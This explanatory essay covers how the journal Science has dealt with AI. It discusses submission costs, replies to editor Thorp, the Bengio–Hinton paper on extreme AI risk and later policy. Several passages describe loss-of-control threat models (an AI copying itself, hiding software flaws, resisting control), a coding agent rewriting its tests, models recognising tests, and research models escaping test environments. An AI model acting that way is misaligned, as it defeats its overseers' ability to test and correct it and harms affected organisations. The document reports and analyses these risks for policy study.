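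The study does not show that LLMs caused the rise in output. A scientist might turn to ChatGPT because she already has three papers to write up. Someone who posts more papers also gives the detector more chances to flag one. The reversal does not mean that AI-assisted papers are worse on average, either. The researchers even found a benefit: authors cited more books and more recent work after they began to use LLMs.

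Newport's *Easy is Overrated* cites a task force at the management journal *Organization Science*, which found that submissions had risen rapidly since 2023 and become much harder to read, while the share with minimal AI text fell from nearly 100% to about 30%. Fake papers have also become easy to produce. dshr (2026) quotes a report on Raphael Wimmer, a German researcher who used an OpenAI tool to write up an experiment he had never done and said that "clogging the scientific publishing pipeline has never been easier".

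Most manuscripts at *Science* never reach peer review, so a typical extra submission needs only a fairly short reading. Plausible papers take more work when they reach reviewers before anyone notices that the argument lacks substance.

### Replies to Thorp

The most detailed reply came from Zhao Bin of Fudan University in Shanghai, who published ten objections to the July editorial. The Chinese site Huxiu reposted them on July 24 as *批驳Science主编最近对AI认识的10个角度* (2026), roughly "Ten angles for refuting the *Science* editor-in-chief's recent view of AI". Zhao accepts that AI invents references and adds to the work of checking, but he compares these faults to the early troubles of the internet and Wikipedia, and thinks Thorp has mistaken temporary problems for permanent ones.

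Zhao is probably right that the models will make fewer mistakes. He notes that anyone could spot an AI-written paper three years ago, while today it takes an expert reviewer. He counts this as progress, but it makes an editor's job harder, because faults that only an expert can find take more work to catch. Better models will reduce that work only if they also get better at checking papers, or if authors use them to write sounder papers and not just more of them.

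He also objects that universities reward scientists for the number of papers they publish, and that people faked and padded papers long before ChatGPT. Bresnahan (2026), in *LLMs and the work of science*, argues similarly, though not in reply to Thorp, that publication counts were a poor measure of scientific contribution before LLMs. This seems true, but the incentives were much the same in 2021, and passable manuscripts have become easier to produce since then. Zhao himself writes that AI has made producing junk papers a hundred times more efficient. Reforming universities might be the better solution, but Thorp can't do that, and he has to pay for the checking in the meantime.

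Zhao also complains that the editorial counts the costs of AI and ignores the gains elsewhere, such as faster drug development. This is a strong objection if the question is whether AI is good for science, since one useful drug would be well worth a few thousand extra hours of editing. But it doesn't refute the narrower claim that publishing has become more expensive, because a drug company's savings don't lower a journal's costs.

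Some of the other objections are unconvincing. Zhao accuses Thorp of setting humans against machines and recommends that AI do the rough screening while people make the judgements, but Thorp described a similar arrangement in January. Zhao also suspects him of defending an incumbent, and says that *Science* was slow and expensive before AI. Thorp does have an interest in persuading people that human editors are worth paying for, but he would also benefit from tools that cut his costs.

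How much AI costs *Science* depends on what it is compared with. If nobody used AI, the journals would probably receive fewer papers and miss more altered images, and many scientists would go back to paying for help with their English. But Thorp can only decide whether the journals use AI tools while authors go on using AI. In that situation, the tools seem worth buying even if they save no time, because more bad papers would get through without them.

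Zhao's fairest complaint is that the July editorial contains no numbers, such as how many more papers the journals now reject because of AI or how often the tools raise false alarms. Thorp writes in his newsletter that he will stay sceptical that AI makes knowledge work cheaper until he sees hard evidence. Hands (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Scholarly Publishing*, asks publishers to evaluate AI more before adopting more of it. AAAS is well placed to do so, and could start by publishing the staff hours it spent per accepted paper in 2019 and in 2026.

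## What has Science published about extreme AI risk and AI policy?

The journal's best-known article on extreme AI risk is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a Policy Forum by 25 researchers. They posted a first version online in October 2023, and *Science* published the final version on May 20, 2024, the day before governments met in Seoul for the second AI safety summit. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI. Their coauthors include Andrew Yao, China's first winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who died before publication.

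The University of Oxford called it an "expert consensus paper" in a press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). The consensus is among its 25 authors, who write in the abstract that researchers do not agree on how extreme risks would arise or how to manage them.

### From rapid progress to loss of control

Bengio and colleagues begin their argument with the speed of AI progress. They report that each year, spending on training the most advanced models was tripling, AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates would make the largest training runs effectively about ten times bigger each year, though the figure for algorithms comes from a study of computer vision and may not hold for language models. AI was also starting to help write code and design chips, which speeds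 up further progress. Bengio and colleagues see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level. They do not predict a date, but they want governments to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people in many critical fields before 2040.

Two years later, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) supported this part of the paper by reporting early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI.

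The second step is autonomy. Companies were trying to build systems that pursue goals on their own, and people had quickly adapted GPT-4 to browse the web and run chemistry experiments. An autonomous system may end up with goals nobody intended. Developers train it with a reward that only approximates what they want, so a coding agent rewarded when its program passes the tests might learn to change the tests. Training also can't cover every situation, and a system that behaved well in training may behave differently in a new one.

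The last step is loss of control. An AI system with the wrong goal might try to stop people from interfering. It could win their trust, acquire money, copy itself to servers around the world, or hide flaws in software and exploit them later. The paper also describes how people could lose control without any plotting by an AI. Companies and armies that check every AI decision will be slower than rivals that don't, so competition may push them to hand over control voluntarily. The paper warns that either route could end in large-scale loss of life, or even human extinction.

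The route through competition is easier to believe because it requires only ordinary commercial and military pressure. The other route requires an AI skilled enough to beat the people trying to stop it. The paper gives no probability for either.

### What the authors propose

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" says that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. That figure excludes companies' unpublished research and depends on what counts as safety research. The paper calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, but does not explain why a third is the right share.

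They would spend some of the money on better tests. Current tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one, because a slightly different setting or a later improvement may bring the ability out. A model might also behave well only because it is being tested.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" proposes a governance plan designed for people who disagree about how fast AI will advance. Governments would write strict rules now that take effect only when AI reaches certain capabilities. People who expect slow progress can support such a law, because it will seldom apply if they are right.

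Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, would have to register their models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. They would also have to give outside auditors access to a model's inner workings from the start of its development. Before taking risky steps, a developer would present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable. Aviation and medical device companies already do this. For systems that might escape human control, governments should be ready to require licences, halt development and demand security that can withstand hackers working for foreign states.

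The paper calls on companies to make if-then commitments until such laws exist. For example, a company might promise that if a model can break into a bank's computers unaided, the company will not release it until specified protections are in place.

The plan's weak point is its reliance on tests to detect dangerous abilities. A rule triggered by such an ability does nothing if the tests miss it, and the paper acknowledges that they can. It therefore recommends large safety margins and would require developers to show that their systems are safe. But if nobody can test a very capable system reliably, no developer can make an honest safety case for it, and the requirement becomes a ban in practice.

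### Objections and replies

Critics had made the main objections to the paper before it appeared. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* collected British academics' responses to the statement, and several of their points also apply to the paper.

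Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, said there was no existential threat "or any evidence for one". Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath complained that the statement gave no specific scenario in which AI could kill eight billion people. The *Science* paper partly addresses Cristianini's complaint by setting out a path to loss of control, but it is much vaguer about how loss of control would lead to extinction.

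The authors admit that they don't know how AI will develop. They argue that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early, and note that society took decades to confront climate change. This is a good argument for precautions that take little effort, such as incident reporting, but a weaker one for licensing, which could delay useful systems for years even if the danger turned out to be small.

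Sharkey's claim that there is no evidence is also harder to defend now than it was in 2023. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Holz's 2026 *Science* article, *Who checks what AI can do?*, describes disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. These incidents are a long way from extinction, but they show AI systems crossing limits that their developers had set.

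Other critics called extreme risk a distraction. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute suspected technology companies of talking about superintelligence to draw attention away from their own decisions. The philosopher Carissa Véliz worried that companies would rather discuss extinction than the erosion of democracy. An essay in Noema warned that regulators might neglect mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

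Bengio and colleagues reply that "this is not a question of either/or", because present and future harms often have similar causes and solutions. That is true of outside audits, which could expose a biased model as well as a dangerous one, but less true of protection against foreign hackers. A regulator with a small staff also still has to choose what to work on first.

Aitken's suspicion about motives doesn't fit this paper well. Most of its authors are academics, though some declared industry ties, and they want governments to restrict AI companies and hold them liable for harm. One of them, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in the Oxford release that "there are more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies."

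### What became of the proposals

Companies and governments have adopted the milder proposals more readily than the strict ones.

| Proposal | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| If-then commitments | Common, but mostly voluntary: 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 |
| Incident reporting | Required by law for the largest developers in the EU and California |
| Rules triggered by capability | Partly adopted in the EU, where the main trigger is the computing power used in training |
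| Outside audits from the start of development | Some outside testing, but no general right to the access the authors wanted |
| Safety cases | No general legal requirement in the US or EU |
| Licences for the most capable systems | Not adopted in the US or EU |
| A third of AI research budgets for safety | No major developer appears to have reported reaching this |

The count of 12 companies comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues, who add that a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn voluntary practices into law. The US government had not yet done so by the middle of the year. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, Khan (2026) describes a week in June when the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published its proposal, and two members of Congress had a bipartisan bill in draft.

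Outside access matters most because the other measures depend on it. An if-then commitment, for example, is worth little if only the company can tell whether the condition has been met. Holz credits the labs for reporting that their models had got out, but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified what happened.

### Other views in the journal

In July 2023, *Science* also ran a guest editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. They observed that big AI companies were investing in AI safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that the technical agenda was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical approach" could limit the dangers of advanced AI.

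Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, explains that sociotechnical AI safety means studying AI as part of wider social systems. A technical researcher might ask whether a hiring program follows its instructions, while Lazar and Nelson would also ask who wrote the instructions and whether a rejected applicant can appeal. Bengio and colleagues mention bias and the values of different populations, but most of their research agenda is about making the AI systems themselves reliable.

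Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes both Nelson's argument for a broader definition and an objection from Mike Solana of the venture capital firm Founders Fund, who called mixing extinction risk with diversity in AI images a "purposeful confusion of terms". He has a point that the two problems need different expertise. But the companies' cuts to their safety teams suggest that harms from existing products can get less attention when people use "safety" only for future dangers.

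The strictest proposal came in April 2024, several weeks before the paper on extreme risks. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that sufficiently capable AI systems that plan far ahead to reach a goal have an incentive to deceive people and resist their control, and that testing is unlikely to reveal this. They concluded that governments should ban developers from building such systems and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

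Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield signed both this article and the May paper on extreme risks, which does not propose an outright ban. The two positions are compatible if governments license systems that developers can show to be safe and ban those they can't. Even so, the May paper on its own recommends a much milder policy.

In July 2025 the journal published a Policy Forum in which 20 academics called for AI policy based on evidence. They wanted governments to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They wrote that scams, privacy violations and sexual abuse images were already causing harm, while the evidence on loss of control was partial and experts disagreed about it. Their recommendations included testing AI systems before release, monitoring them afterwards, more disclosure by companies,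 and legal protection for independent researchers who probe the systems for faults.

The 20 academics also warn against waiting for proof, and recall how tobacco companies used uncertainty to delay regulation. So they disagree less than it seems with Cohen and colleagues, who want a ban before anyone has seen the danger. They recommend agreeing in advance how to respond to particular evidence, much as Bengio and colleagues do. Nelson and the computer scientist Dawn Song were among the 20, and Song had also signed the paper on extreme risks.

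The main disagreement is over how much testing can prove. The 20 academics see better testing as a main source of the evidence that policy needs. Bengio and colleagues think tests are useful but can't establish safety on their own. Cohen and colleagues expect tests to fail for the most dangerous systems, because a system that is good at deception would pass them. The more recent finding that models can often recognise when they are being tested supports Cohen and colleagues' worry, though it doesn't show that every capable planner would use this ability to deceive people.

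In a June 2026 guest editorial, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warned that AI is coming to understand people better than people understand AI, according to a Chinese news report (Liu, 2026, *《科学》杂志刊发社论称：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解*). They described three causes. AI increasingly designs other AI in ways that humans can't follow. AI systems talk to each other, and their exchanges may drift away from human language and reasoning. They also learn what people fear and want from their conversations with users.

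Horvitz and West worry that AI will tell people what they expect to hear, and that people will stop questioning it. They therefore want people to watch how AI systems behave and also notice how AI changes human goals and judgement. An audit of the kind Bengio and colleagues propose could easily miss those changes, since a model might pass every safety test and still make its users less sceptical.

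### A paper with restricted data

In 2025 the editors had to decide whether to publish research that could itself help someone do harm, a harder decision than whether to publish opinions about dangerous AI.

Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests for dangerous sequences. In computer-based tests, Microsoft researchers and their partners found that AI protein-design tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the screening software missed them. They borrowed a practice from cybersecurity and kept the weakness secret while they worked with DNA companies and others to fix it. *Science* published the paper, by Bruce Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, on October 2, 2025, after companies had widely adopted the fixes.

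The journal's data-sharing rule allows exceptions for security, and here full publication might have shown someone how to evade the screening. Horvitz describes the solution in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. The researchers consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations, some of which wanted everything made public for reproducibility, while others urged restraint. The researchers settled on managed access, in which only applicants who pass a check can get the hazardous material.

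The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, runs the scheme and sorts the data and code into tiers by hazard. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS can release material more widely if the danger decreases, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

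*Science* agreed to publish the paper on these terms. Horvitz, writing about his own paper, believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage hazardous information, and he thanks Thorp, Vinson and another editor, Michael Funk. Accepting the arrangement once does not commit the journal to accepting it again.

The decision looks right, because refusing the paper would have kept useful work from other biosecurity researchers, and printing everything could have helped an attacker. But a scientist who doubts the results must ask a committee for the material needed to check them, and Microsoft, whose researchers helped write the paper, gave IBBIS the endowment that pays for the scheme. Nothing suggests that the committee would turn away a critic, but it would help if IBBIS published how many applications it refuses and why.

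The same question soon came up for biology more generally. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, discusses the *Science* Policy Forum "Biological data governance in an age of AI" alongside a January 2026 report from the biosecurity group NTI | bio. The report proposes managed access to biological AI tools themselves, with stricter limits for riskier tools.

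### Thorp on extreme risk

Thorp does not appear to have said publicly whether he thinks AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. The closest he comes is in his January 2026 newsletter, where he jokingly complains about salespeople whose AI tools will supposedly save his life "from the coming apocalypse". He is making fun of the sales pitch, so the remark is weak evidence of what he thinks of the risk.

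Thorp does discuss more immediate harms. He expects AI to change jobs and is confident that it will make life worse for many lower-paid workers by increasing surveillance. Writing about whether AI saves money, he also says he is conditioned never to believe people who tell him that "this time is different". That could be read as scepticism about extreme risk, which depends on AI being unlike earlier technologies, but someone can doubt that AI saves money and still fear that it will become dangerous.
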